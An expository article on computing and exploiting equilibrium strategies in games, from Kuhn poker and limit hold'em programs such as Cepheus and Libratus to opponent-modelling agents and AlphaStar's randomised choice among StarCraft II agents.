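In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a poker game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 can bet one more chip or check, which means passing without a bet. After a bet, player 2 can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. After a check, player 2 can also check or bet, and if player 2 bets, player 1 calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

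A player should never call with a jack or fold a king. The hard decisions are whether to bluff with a jack and whether to call with a queen.

Suppose player 1 checks with a queen and player 2 bets. Player 2 is equally likely to have a king, which always bets, or a jack, which bluffs with probability b. Folding costs player 1 one chip. Calling wins 2 chips from a jack and loses 2 to a king, for an average of

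(2b − 2) / (1 + b).

This equals −1, the same as folding, when b = 1/3. Player 2 then bluffs once for every three bets with a king.

Player 1 has to call often enough that player 2 gains nothing by bluffing with a jack. Suppose player 1 always checks first. Player 2 then loses one chip by checking with a jack. A bluff wins one chip if player 1 folds a queen, but loses two if player 1 calls with a queen or has the king. On average, bluffing and checking give player 2 the same result when player 1 calls with a queen a third of the time.

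Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, list the complete equilibrium strategies. Player 2 also calls a first bet with a queen a third of the time. Player 1 has a whole family of equilibrium strategies, one for each number α between 0 and 1/3: bet first with a jack with probability α and with a king with probability 3α, never bet first with a queen, and call with a queen with probability 1/3 + α. With α = 0, the six equally likely deals turn out as follows:

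| Player 1 | Player 2 | What happens | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | player 2 bets, player 1 folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | player 2 bluffs 1/3 of the time, player 1 calls 1/3 of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | player 2 bets, player 1 calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | player 2 bluffs 1/3 of the time, player 1 calls | +4/3 |
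| King | Queen | both check | +1 |

These add up to −1/3, so the game is worth −1/18 of a chip per hand to player 1. Player 2 has the advantage of seeing player 1's first move before acting.

If player 2 bluffs at the equilibrium rate, player 1 loses one chip on average when holding a queen and facing a bet, whether it calls or folds, even if it knows that rate exactly. Player 1 can exploit other rates. If player 2 never bluffs, player 1 can average +1/18 of a chip per hand by folding every queen to a bet and betting every king. If player 2 bluffs with every jack, player 1 can average +1/6 by calling with every queen. Never bluffing therefore has an exploitability of 1/9 of a chip per hand, and always bluffing has an exploitability of 2/9.

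### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Kuhn poker has 12 decision points, counting all the hands a player cannot tell apart as one. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a real poker game with fixed bet sizes, has 3.19 × 10¹⁴, according to Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013), in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*. To find strategies for games of this kind, researchers mostly use *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. It places a separate low-regret learner at every decision point and has the program play against itself:

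1. Start with any strategy, such as choosing evenly everywhere.
2. At each decision point, work out what each action would earn on average, and subtract what the current strategy earns there.
3. Multiply this difference by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that point if the player were trying to reach it. Add the result to a running total for the action.
4. On the next pass, choose each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals.
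5. After many passes, use the average of all the strategies.

In Kuhn poker, player 1 may hold a queen and face a bet. If both players start by choosing each action with equal probability, the bet is as likely to come from a jack as from a king. Calling then averages 0, folding loses 1, and the current mixture of the two averages −0.5, so calling has a regret of +0.5 and folding has a regret of −0.5. Player 1 gets a queen in a third of hands and player 2 would bet in half of those, so each regret is multiplied by 1/6, giving totals of +1/12 and −1/12. On the next pass, player 1 always calls with the queen. When frequent calls make bluffing unprofitable, player 2's totals shift towards checking with the jack, which makes calling less attractive.

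A player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at individual decision points, and each of those grows more slowly than the number of passes. Both players therefore have low regret, so their average strategies approach equilibrium.

The method has to store totals for every decision point. Bard and colleagues calculated that limit hold'em would need 4.54 petabytes of memory, so programs of that period solved a smaller game that treated similar hands as identical. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) sorted hands into five groups by strength in each betting round, which cut the game from about 9 × 10¹⁷ states to 6.45 × 10⁹. An equilibrium of the smaller game can have weaknesses in the real one.

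### Cepheus and Libratus

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. They used a faster version of the algorithm, compressed the stored totals and did not group any hands. Cepheus had an exploitability of less than one *millibet* (a thousandth of the smaller fixed bet) per hand. For comparison, *Strategy Purification and Thresholding* (Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, 2012) gives an exploitability of 235 millibets for a program from the same university that competed in 2010. Bowling and colleagues judged that a lifetime of play would be too short to tell Cepheus from a perfect player. They put its strategy on a website, where anyone could look up how often it would bet, call or fold with a given hand.

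In no-limit hold'em, players choose their own bet sizes, which makes the game far too large for this approach. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, started from a strategy for a simplified game with a limited set of bet sizes. As a hand went on, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand.

Such a calculation is difficult because the best strategy in one part of a game can depend on parts that play never reaches (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*). In Kuhn poker, for example, player 1 should call with a queen after checking with probability 1/3 + α, which depends on how often player 1 would have bet with a king. A program that examined only the position after the check could not work out the right rate. Safe methods therefore require that the opponent gain no more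 by steering play into the recalculated part than under the original strategy. Libratus could also calculate a reply to a bet size that its plan did not include, whereas earlier programs treated the bet as the nearest size in their own plans. According to Brown and Sandholm, these techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top humans at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em.

The match took place in Pittsburgh in January 2017. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all professionals in two-player no-limit hold'em, played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. They looked for weaknesses together, compared notes in the evenings and tried unusual bet sizes. Each night, Libratus calculated strategies for some of the bet sizes that the players had used often and its plan covered poorly, then added those strategies to the plan. Chou said that whenever the players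 found a weakness, it was gone the next day. Libratus won by about 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets).

The professionals were looking for gaps in Libratus's approximate equilibrium strategy. Libratus used their bets to decide which gaps to repair, but it made the repairs with new equilibrium calculations, not a model of the players' habits. The players therefore could not profit by misleading it about those habits.

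### What equilibrium play fails to win

In Kuhn poker, player 1 could profit from an opponent who never bluffs or who always bluffs with a jack. But if player 1 plays an equilibrium strategy, both opponents win 1/18 of a chip per hand from player 1, as a perfect player would. Equilibrium play profits from outright blunders, such as calling with a jack, but not from reasonable moves made in the wrong proportions.

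Johanson and colleagues measured how much a program gives up by playing safe in limit hold'em. One of their opponents was A60, a failed experimental program that would lose more than twice as much to a good counter-strategy as a player who folded every hand. Their equilibrium program won only 93 millibets per hand from A60, while a program that modelled A60 won 2,170.

Johanson and colleagues modelled an opponent by counting its actions at each decision point in a simplified game, typically over 5 million hands against a simple program that called and raised at random. They then computed a best response to those frequencies. They applied the method to seven opponents, and each best response beat the opponent it was designed for but did badly against most of the other programs. Even A60, one of the seven, beat all six best responses designed for the others.

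Small differences between opponents also mattered. Two opponents came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to the first won 106 millibets per hand against it, while the best response to the second won only 75 against the first.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues' remedy, the *restricted Nash response*, allows for the chance that the model is wrong. The program plays an equilibrium strategy of a modified game. In each hand of this game, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise use any strategy, and the program is not told which case applies. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1.

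Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect of p. Suppose the model is the 60-20-20 player, who favours rock:

| Value of p | Restricted Nash response | Average win if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 5/9 | each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| between 5/9 and 5/6 | rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| above 5/6 | always paper | 0.4 | 1 |

The middle response wins two-thirds of what is available at a third of the risk. A simpler compromise, playing paper a third of the time and drawing from the even mixture otherwise, is just as exploitable but wins only 0.13. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any p above zero, no equally or less exploitable strategy earns more against the model than the response for that p.

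In the poker experiments they set p separately for each opponent so that the response would have an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand in the simplified game. These are the results for A60, with the averages taken over eight programs that include A60 and the equilibrium program:

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −142 | −701 |
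| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | +78 | −45 |
| Equilibrium strategy | +93 | +56 | 0 |

The restricted response gave up almost three-quarters of the winnings from A60, but still won six times as much as the equilibrium strategy. It was also less sensitive to small changes in the opponent. Using the response designed for one of the two closely related opponents against the other cost only 6 millibets.

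A program still has to find out which response suits the opponent it meets. Bard and colleagues prepared robust responses from records of programs in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. During a match, their agent shifted probability towards the responses that seemed to be earning most, using a rule closely related to multiplicative weights. They tested it on the 2011 competitors, for which it had no prepared responses. With four responses, it averaged 317 thousandths of a big blind per hand and would have won the event for total winnings, ahead of a program that averaged 277. The group's actual entry had come third with 224. With a larger set of responses, the agent's average was lower, at 290, probably because it needed more hands to choose among them.

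### Risking only the opponent's gifts

A restricted Nash response can lose its whole allowance on every hand if the opponent adapts. *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) presents a way to exploit mistakes and still average at least the value of the game over the match. The player starts with an equilibrium strategy and keeps a running balance of what the opponent has given away. On each hand, the player may use the most profitable strategy whose exploitability is no larger than the balance.

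For example, suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker uses the equilibrium strategy with α = 1/3, which bets every king. If player 2 calls these bets with a jack, player 2 loses 2 chips instead of 1. Player 1 has the king and player 2 the jack in one hand in six, so the mistake gives player 1 an average of an extra sixth of a chip per hand. After 12 hands the balance is 2 chips on average, and player 1 can begin to deviate. An opponent who made the mistakes deliberately, to lure player 1 into deviating, can win back only the chips lost through those mistakes.

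The balance counts expected winnings because a run of good cards is not a gift from the opponent. If it counted actual chips, a lucky player would start taking risks that were not covered by the opponent's gifts. When a fold hides the opponent's card, the player also has to assume it was the card that would make the fold the smallest gift.

The 60-20-20 player in rock-paper-scissors loses nothing on average to the even mixture, so the balance stays at zero and a safe player can never start exploiting the preference for rock. The same is true of a Kuhn poker player whose only fault is bluffing at the wrong rate. A safe player can profit from such faults only after the opponent has also made a different kind of mistake.

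The size of the game is a further problem. Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the method in Kuhn poker, and Bard and colleagues doubted that it could work in large games, where measuring a strategy's exploitability takes too long to do during play. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that programs for large poker games can start only from approximate equilibria, whereas existing safe methods typically assume an exact one.

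### Playing better with less randomness

Ganzfried and colleagues tried removing randomness from computed strategies. In *purification*, the program always takes the action with the highest probability in its strategy. (Harsanyi's purification theorem, about private payoffs, is a different idea.) In *thresholding*, a milder version, the program drops every action below some probability and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

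Researchers tested purification in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings, two rounds of betting and one shared card. They computed 24 strategies, most of them in simplified versions of the game that treated some different cards as the same, and played each against an equilibrium strategy for the full game. Purification improved 19 of the 24. The best unpurified strategy lost 43.8 millibets per hand, and the best purified one lost 1.9.

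Ganzfried and colleagues also entered two programs in the no-limit events of the 2010 competition, identical except that one used purification and the other dropped only actions with a probability below 15%. The purified program won the event decided by total winnings. It also beat the other version by 0.08 big blinds per hand and did better than it against all but one of their opponents.

This is compatible with the case for mixing, because a computed strategy contains two kinds of randomness. Some of it belongs to the equilibrium of the real game. The rest comes from grouping hands together or stopping the calculation early, and can put small probabilities on actions that are mistakes. Purification removes many of these. It also removes the useful randomness, but by the indifference condition this loses nothing against an opponent who plays a fixed equilibrium strategy. Of the 17 competing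 programs in 2010 that came with a description, 15 played a fixed strategy.

An opponent who does adapt can exploit the missing randomness. If player 2 in Kuhn poker purifies the equilibrium strategy, player 2 never bluffs with a jack or calls with a queen, because the equilibrium strategy does each with a probability of only 1/3. Player 2 still wins 1/18 of a chip per hand against an equilibrium strategy, but player 1 can now bluff with every jack and win 1/6 of a chip per hand.

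Ganzfried and colleagues measured this risk for two programs from the limit event, their own GS6 and Alberta's Hyperborean. The figures are exploitabilities in millibets per hand:

| Program | Unchanged | Actions under 5% dropped | Under 15% | Under 25% | Purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS6 | 464 | 326 | 318 | 335 | 350 |
| Hyperborean | 235 | 244 | 259 | 278 | 437 |

Even full purification made GS6 safer, but every step towards it made Hyperborean less safe. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that Hyperborean was based on a more detailed simplification of the game, so less of its randomness was error. Purification therefore mainly repairs rough strategies. Cepheus, whose exploitability is less than one millibet, would gain almost no safety from it.

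### Recent opponent-modelling agents

Research since 2025 has gone back to small games, where exact best responses are available. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, improves the model itself. Murgoci and colleagues' AlphaExploitem and the agent in *StratFormer* are neural networks that read the history of a match and adjust their play. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combine restricted responses with a check before each change of strategy. Their main results per hand were:

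| Work | Game | Opponents | Gain from modelling | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganzfried | Kuhn poker | 100 random fixed strategies | 0.40 chips over the best equilibrium strategy | not measured |
| *StratFormer* | Leduc | 12 biased versions of equilibrium play | 0.106 big blinds over equilibrium play | not measured |
| Murgoci and colleagues | Leduc | 12 hand-made styles not used in training | 0.64 big blinds over the same agent without its memory | not measured |
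| Li and Huang | Leduc | 24, half with isolated blunders and half with small errors throughout | 0.209 chips over equilibrium play | at most 0.150 chips |

Unlike moves in rock-paper-scissors, folded cards stay hidden in poker, so a program cannot simply count what an opponent does with each card. Some earlier methods drew a few possible strategies at random before the match and judged which fitted best. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, such a model can never become accurate if the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and none of the sampled strategies plays it more than 50%. Ganzfried's algorithm searches all possible strategies for the one that best explains both the visible and the hidden results, given some initial assumptions. After 3,000 hands it earned 0.573 chips per hand, compared with 0.576 for a player who knew the opponent's strategy from the start.

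These opponents were very weak because Ganzfried drew their strategies at random, and those strategies never changed. The program plays a full best response to its model, so nothing limits its losses if an opponent changes strategy. Playing the best response can also stop a program from collecting the observations it needs to correct its model.

The average gain in *StratFormer* depends heavily on one opponent, an extremely aggressive player from whom the agent won 0.821 big blinds more than equilibrium play did. Without that opponent, the average gain falls to about 0.04 big blinds. Against an opponent that called slightly too often, the agent did 0.171 big blinds worse than equilibrium play, apparently because it bluffed a player who rarely folds.

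AlphaExploitem trained against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider range of its past versions and a set of deliberately flawed players. In Leduc poker, it won 1.16 big blinds per hand from flawed players it had not played before, but only 0.52 when Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands from it. In Kuhn poker, where each hand reveals less about the opponent, it won 0.10 with the record and 0.03 without it.

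Both papers offer their agent's results against an equilibrium strategy as evidence of sound play, but these results are only weak evidence that the agents are safe. The agent in *StratFormer* did 0.050 big blinds per hand worse than equilibrium play, and AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc. The purified Kuhn player does as well as possible against an equilibrium strategy, yet loses heavily to a best response. An equilibrium opponent does not adjust to exploit mistakes in an agent's frequencies, so the test does not reveal the weaknesses an adaptive opponent would attack.

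Li and Huang's agent tests for those weaknesses. It starts with equilibrium play and changes only when a statistical test shows that the opponent takes some action clearly more or less often than an equilibrium player would. It then assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence and computes a restricted response. Before using this response, it calculates how much a best-responding opponent could win from it, and discards it if that amount exceeds a set limit of 0.15 chips per hand. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's profit but cannot push its expected loss past the limit.

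For comparison, Li and Huang built an agent with the same model that played the full best response half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. It gained slightly more, 0.227 chips per hand, but its exploitability reached 2.04, almost 14 times the limit. They also tested an opponent that showed an obvious weakness as bait and then switched to a best response. The agent with the limit lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match, while a version without the limit lost 1.25.

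The limit allows a small expected loss on every hand, so the guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, but the agent can exploit an opponent's wrong frequencies without waiting for a gift. The agent still misses most of the possible profit, since a player who knew each opponent's strategy would have gained 1.169 chips per hand.

Much of the shortfall comes from the agent waiting for evidence. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each kind of situation. Twelve opponents made small errors throughout their play. The agent had begun to exploit one of them after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

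## AlphaStar's matches and the random choice among agents

A poker program can set a probability for every action at every decision point if the game is small enough. StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game, is far too large for that, with about 10²⁶ legal actions at every step, according to DeepMind's announcement *AlphaStar* (2019). For its program's first matches against professionals, DeepMind mixed among a handful of complete, separately trained agents and used a different one in each game.

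### The matches of December 2018

Each side in StarCraft II starts with a small base, gathers resources and builds an army to destroy the other. A player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units, and can see the enemy's side of the map only by sending something there. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals*, Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar project, compares ordinary play to continuous rock-paper-scissors. A player may invest in spaceships, invisible units or a mass of one kind of troops, and each choice beats some replies and loses to others. Players also use "cheese", a sneaky gamble such as hiding buildings next to the enemy's base, which tends to win if the enemy misses it and lose otherwise.

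AlphaStar's first professional opponent was Dario "TLO" Wünsch, whom it beat 5-0 on 12 December 2018. He normally plays Zerg, but AlphaStar could play only Protoss, so both sides played Protoss. Synced (2019) reports that he prepared with about a hundred games and rated his own Protoss play as "not pro level", though still in the top percentile. A week later AlphaStar also won 5-0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, whom DeepMind described as one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players.

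DeepMind announced both results on 24 January 2019 and had MaNa play one more game live. In the ten earlier games AlphaStar could see everything visible on the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera. In the live game MaNa beat a prototype that also had to use a camera and had trained for only seven days. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, he scouted carefully, saw the prototype massing a unit called the Stalker, and overpowered it with an army of Immortals.

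MaNa had never played this agent, so he had no record of its habits and learned what it was doing during the game. Drawing a new agent for each game cannot prevent this, because it hides the plan only until a scout sees it. The camera interface and the short training may also have weakened the prototype, although DeepMind internally rated it nearly level with an agent that did not need a camera.

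### From a league to a mixture

DeepMind first trained neural networks to imitate recorded human games, then entered them in a *league*, a population of agents that trained against one another. New competitors branched off from existing ones, while the originals stayed in the league as frozen copies. DeepMind kept the population varied by giving the agents different goals, such as beating a particular rival, or beating a range of rivals while building more of a certain unit. The league ran for 14 days and produced hundreds of competitors.

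Such a population may have no single best agent. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, a paper from the same laboratory, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) describe how to choose among agents that beat each other in cycles. The agents first play one another often enough to fill a table of win rates. Subtracting one half from every entry gives the payoff table of a *restricted game*, in which each player may only pick from the listed agents. The equilibrium of that game gives the probability of drawing each agent.

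Suppose the league has three agents with these win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| **B** | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| **C** | 80% | 40% | 50% |

At equilibrium, the player draws A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/3. Each of the three agents wins exactly half its games against this mixture. C has the best average record, but the player draws B most often because only B beats C.

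DeepMind calls the equilibrium of AlphaStar's league its "Nash distribution" and describes it as the least exploitable set of complementary competitors. The newest agents had the most weight in it, which suggests that the league was improving and not just cycling through the same strategies.

This mixture is safe only against the agents in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a population that contains rock and paper but no scissors. Its equilibrium is to play paper every time, which looks safe in the table but has an exploitability of 1 in the full game, because scissors always beats it. An agent that looks hopeless may also belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has trained yet. TLO and MaNa were not in AlphaStar's table, so the equilibrium calculation gave no guarantee against them. The reason for using it anyway was that a large and varied league would probably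 contain something close to whatever a human might try.

### A counter to the previous game

According to a reader's comment under *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, TLO did not know that each of his five games used a different agent, and he tried strategies to counter what he had just seen. In game 2, he was therefore using a plan made to beat the agent from game 1 against a different agent with a different plan.

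The comment is second-hand, but other reports are consistent with it. Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) describes a completely different strategy in each of TLO's five games, and MaNa also said he saw different strategies in almost every game. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* counts 11 agents across the 11 games. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vinyals says that two of the ten agents in the recorded games used cheesy strategies. A professional who had just lost to one of those might well have prepared for another, and so been weaker against a normal opening.

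How much the rotation contributed to the 10-0 score is unknown. The agents also had the wider view, their clicks could be more precise than a human's, and TLO was playing his second-choice race. A fair test would have had the same professional play many games against one agent and many against a rotation of agents. Vinyals does not consider the agents unbeatable, and thinks it mattered that the players had little idea what to expect. Five games also gave each player little time to learn an opponent's habits. If a professional usually needs several losses to work out a counter, even a single fixed agent might have won 5-0.

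### One draw per game or one per move

AlphaStar's opponents faced a *mixed strategy* in the original sense, in which one random draw at the start selects a complete plan. The solutions to the poker games are *behaviour strategies*, which have separate probabilities for each decision and a new draw every time. In 1953 Harold Kuhn, who invented the three-card poker game, showed when the two kinds of strategy are interchangeable.

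A game has *perfect recall* if the rules let each player remember everything they knew and did at their earlier moves. Kuhn proved that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, meaning one that reaches each position in the game with the same probability. Foo and Schipper (2025) state this result for ordinary games in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, and note that most textbooks give only half of it, that perfect recall is sufficient.

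An example with two agents shows why memory is needed. One agent hides buildings near the enemy and then attacks, while the other expands its economy and then builds a large army. If the program redrew an agent at each step, half of its games would combine the start of one plan with the end of the other, and it might attack with an army it had never built. In the equivalent behaviour strategy, only the opening is random, and the rest of the game follows the plan that the opening began. A player who could not remember the opening could not do this, whatever odds they used at the two steps.

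With more complicated agents, the equivalent behaviour strategy keeps a running probability for each one:

P(agent i, given the choices so far) = wᵢLᵢ / Σ wⱼLⱼ,

where wᵢ is the chance of drawing agent i at the start and Lᵢ is the chance that agent i would have made all the choices so far in the positions that arose. The player then averages the agents' odds for the next action, using these probabilities as weights. An opponent who knows the agents and has seen all of those choices can do the same sum. The equivalence therefore covers the information that leaks as well as the moves. Replacing the single draw with equivalent move-by-move draws would not make the player any harder to predict.

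The two methods do differ in how easy it is to compute a good mixture. In *XDO*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021) study a game in which player 1 picks one of two tables and both players then play rock-paper-scissors there. A complete plan for player 2 includes a move for each table, so there are nine plans. With ten tables there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but a behaviour strategy would need only three probabilities at each table.

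McAleer and colleagues tested a standard method that starts with a few plans, solves the game restricted to the current plans, adds a best response to the solution and repeats. In 122 of 150 trials on the two-table game, it added all nine of player 2's plans. Three would have been enough, but the method had no way to identify them. A player who chooses "rock at both tables", "paper at both" or "scissors at both" with equal probability is equally likely to play each move at either table.

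The XDO algorithm lets the player combine plans during the game. At each decision point, it allows any action that at least one plan in the collection would take there, and computes the best probabilities for choosing among those actions. Because it computes new probabilities for each position, it can avoid the senseless combinations that can result from redrawing an agent at every step. The number of rounds it needs grows at most in proportion to the number of decision points, while the best known upper bound for the standard method grows exponentially. In Leduc poker, XDO needed about a tenth as many rounds as the standard method. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of such methods, lists several later variants.

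### What two rocks reveal

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player has three agents. Each plays a different move 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% of the time each. The player picks one agent at random, with equal chances, and uses it for the whole match. The opponent knows all this but not which agent was drawn.

In round 1, the random draw of an agent gives complete protection. Rock, paper and scissors each have a probability of (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 1/3, so no reply earns anything on average.

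Now suppose the player shows rock twice. The agent that favours rock would do so with probability 0.36, and each of the others with probability 0.04. Since all three were equally likely at the start, the chance that the player is using the rock-lover is now

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.82.

The chance of rock in round 3 is 0.82 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 53%, which leaves about 24% each for paper and scissors. Playing paper therefore earns the opponent about 0.29 a round, nearly three-quarters of the 0.4 it would earn if the opponent were certain which agent it faced.

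| Record so far | Chance of the rock-lover | What paper earns next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0 |
| rock | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| rock, rock | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| rock, rock, rock | 0.93 | 0.36 |

The opponent is lucky to see two identical moves in a row. Averaged over all possible records of earlier moves, the best reply earns the opponent 0.16 points in round 2, 0.19 in round 3, 0.22 in round 4 and 0.26 in round 5, or about 0.83 over a five-round match. If the player drew a new agent before every round, each move would again be equally likely regardless of the earlier moves, and the opponent's average gain would be zero in every round.

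The player could also have set new odds for each round. After one rock, a behaviour strategy that plays rock 44% of the time and the other moves 28% each is equivalent to keeping the same agent, so it loses exactly as much. The protection comes from making each new choice independent of everything the opponent has seen.

AlphaStar met that condition better between games than within them. Each agent made thousands of choices in a game, and the early ones were evidence about the later ones. An opponent who saw two buildings that only one agent was likely to build could probably identify the agent and predict its later choices. Some of this is unavoidable, since an army has to come from buildings that already exist. StarCraft players can limit what they reveal by keeping scouts out, or by opening in a way that suits several plans.

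### Five agents without replacement

DeepMind reports that it sampled the agents without replacement, so none played twice. Separate draws from the full set before each game could have repeated an agent. According to Engadget, DeepMind had picked five agents for the five games against TLO, so each was certain to play once and only the order was random.

That rule works perfectly against an opponent who prepares for the previous agent, because the previous agent never returns. With fresh, even draws from the same five, such an opponent would guess right in one of every five games after the first. But the rule fails against someone who knows of it, knows the five agents and can recognise them when they appear:

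| Game | Agents still to come | Chance of naming the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 100% |

By game 5 only one agent remains, so the informed opponent knows which it will face. Over the whole match, that opponent names the right agent 2.3 times on average, compared with once if each game's agent is drawn from all five. The three agents from the rock-paper-scissors example would become predictable in a similar way if each had to play one round and the opponent learned after each round which had played. The opponent's best reply would earn nothing in the first round, 0.2 in the second and the full 0.4 in the third.

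Never repeating an agent is an extreme form of the tennis players' habit of switching too often. It was safe for AlphaStar because its opponents did not know the rule and had never seen the agents. Even if TLO had worked out the rule after four games, he would have learned only that he did not need to prepare for those four agents in the fifth.

Using every agent once also discards the equilibrium probabilities. In the league of three agents above, the equilibrium uses A in a sixth of games, B in half and C in a third, and no agent in the league can beat it more than half the time. If each agent plays one game in three instead, an opponent who always uses C wins 57% of games. The loss would be smaller if the equilibrium gave all the chosen agents similar probabilities.

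### A few leaked bits

Knowing which agent will play next is an extreme case of a leak. An opponent might instead learn only that the next strategy involves flying units, or that it is not one of the cheesy ones. Alon, Emek and colleagues (2010), in *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, worked out how much a player can lose when an opponent has such partial knowledge.

They consider games that a player either wins or loses. The player draws a pure strategy from a mixture, and q is the value of the game, here the chance of winning that the player can guarantee when nothing leaks. The opponent knows the mixture and then learns the answers to b yes-or-no questions about the draw, or b *bits*, before choosing a reply. If the opponent can choose the questions, no mixture guarantees the player a chance of winning above

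q^(2^b).

Each additional bit squares this limit. If q is 0.9, one bit lowers the limit to 0.81, and three bits lower it to 0.43.

The proof builds the opponent's set of replies one at a time. Whatever mixture the player uses, some reply beats at least 10% of the draws, by probability, because otherwise the player could win more than 90% of the time. Among the remaining draws, some other reply must beat at least 10% for the same reason, which leaves at most 81% of the original draws unbeaten. With b leaked bits, the opponent can tell which of 2^b prepared replies to use, so the proof can repeat this step 2^b times, leaving at most 0.9^(2^b) of the draws unbeaten.

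The limit is a ceiling, and the player may do worse. Suppose the player hides a coin in one of ten boxes and the opponent may open one. With nothing leaked, the player wins 90% of the time by choosing a box at random. One bit lets the opponent divide the boxes into two groups and learn which group holds the coin, so there is now one right box to open in each group instead of one overall:

| Leaked bits | Limit from the theorem | Player's chance in the ten-box game |
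|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0 |

For small leaks, the player cannot do much worse than this. Alon and colleagues show that a player using the ordinary equilibrium mixture always keeps at least 1 − 2^b(1 − q). For q = 0.9, this bound exactly matches the figures in the right-hand column until they reach zero. They also prove that the limit in the middle column is almost exact for some large games.

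Having many strategies to choose from helps the player surprisingly little, because the opponent only needs to know which of a fairly small number of replies will beat the chosen one. If q is 0.9 and the player has a thousand pure strategies, an opponent who learns 7 bits about the player's choice can reduce the player's chance of winning to zero, although identifying the strategy would take 10 bits. With a million strategies, 8 bits are enough, and identifying the strategy would take 20.

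For two evenly matched players, q is 0.5, and a single well-chosen bit can reduce a player's chances to 25% or less. A StarCraft scout usually does less damage. The theorem assumes the opponent can choose the most harmful question and learn the answer before committing to anything, whereas a scout sees only what happens to be in view, perhaps too late for the opponent to change plans. If the opponent has to fix the questions in advance and the player can see them before choosing a mixture, several bits barely reduce the player's chances in some large games.

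The leak from AlphaStar's fifth game also revealed less than a full leak in the theorem would. Someone who knew which agent was next would still not have known its moves, because each agent's network chose its actions partly at random. Similarly, an opponent who knows it is playing the rock-lover gains 0.4 points a round, but would gain a full point if it knew the rock-lover's next move.

### The 2019 system and its single agents

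In October 2019, DeepMind published *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) in *Nature*. The paper describes a new version of AlphaStar, trained for all three races and given a camera and tighter limits on how fast it could act. This version no longer drew from a set of agents. DeepMind's announcement of the paper (2019) describes the agent for each race as a single neural network.

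DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which matches players of similar strength. The final agents won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Their ratings put them in Grandmaster, the highest division, and above 99.8% of ranked players.

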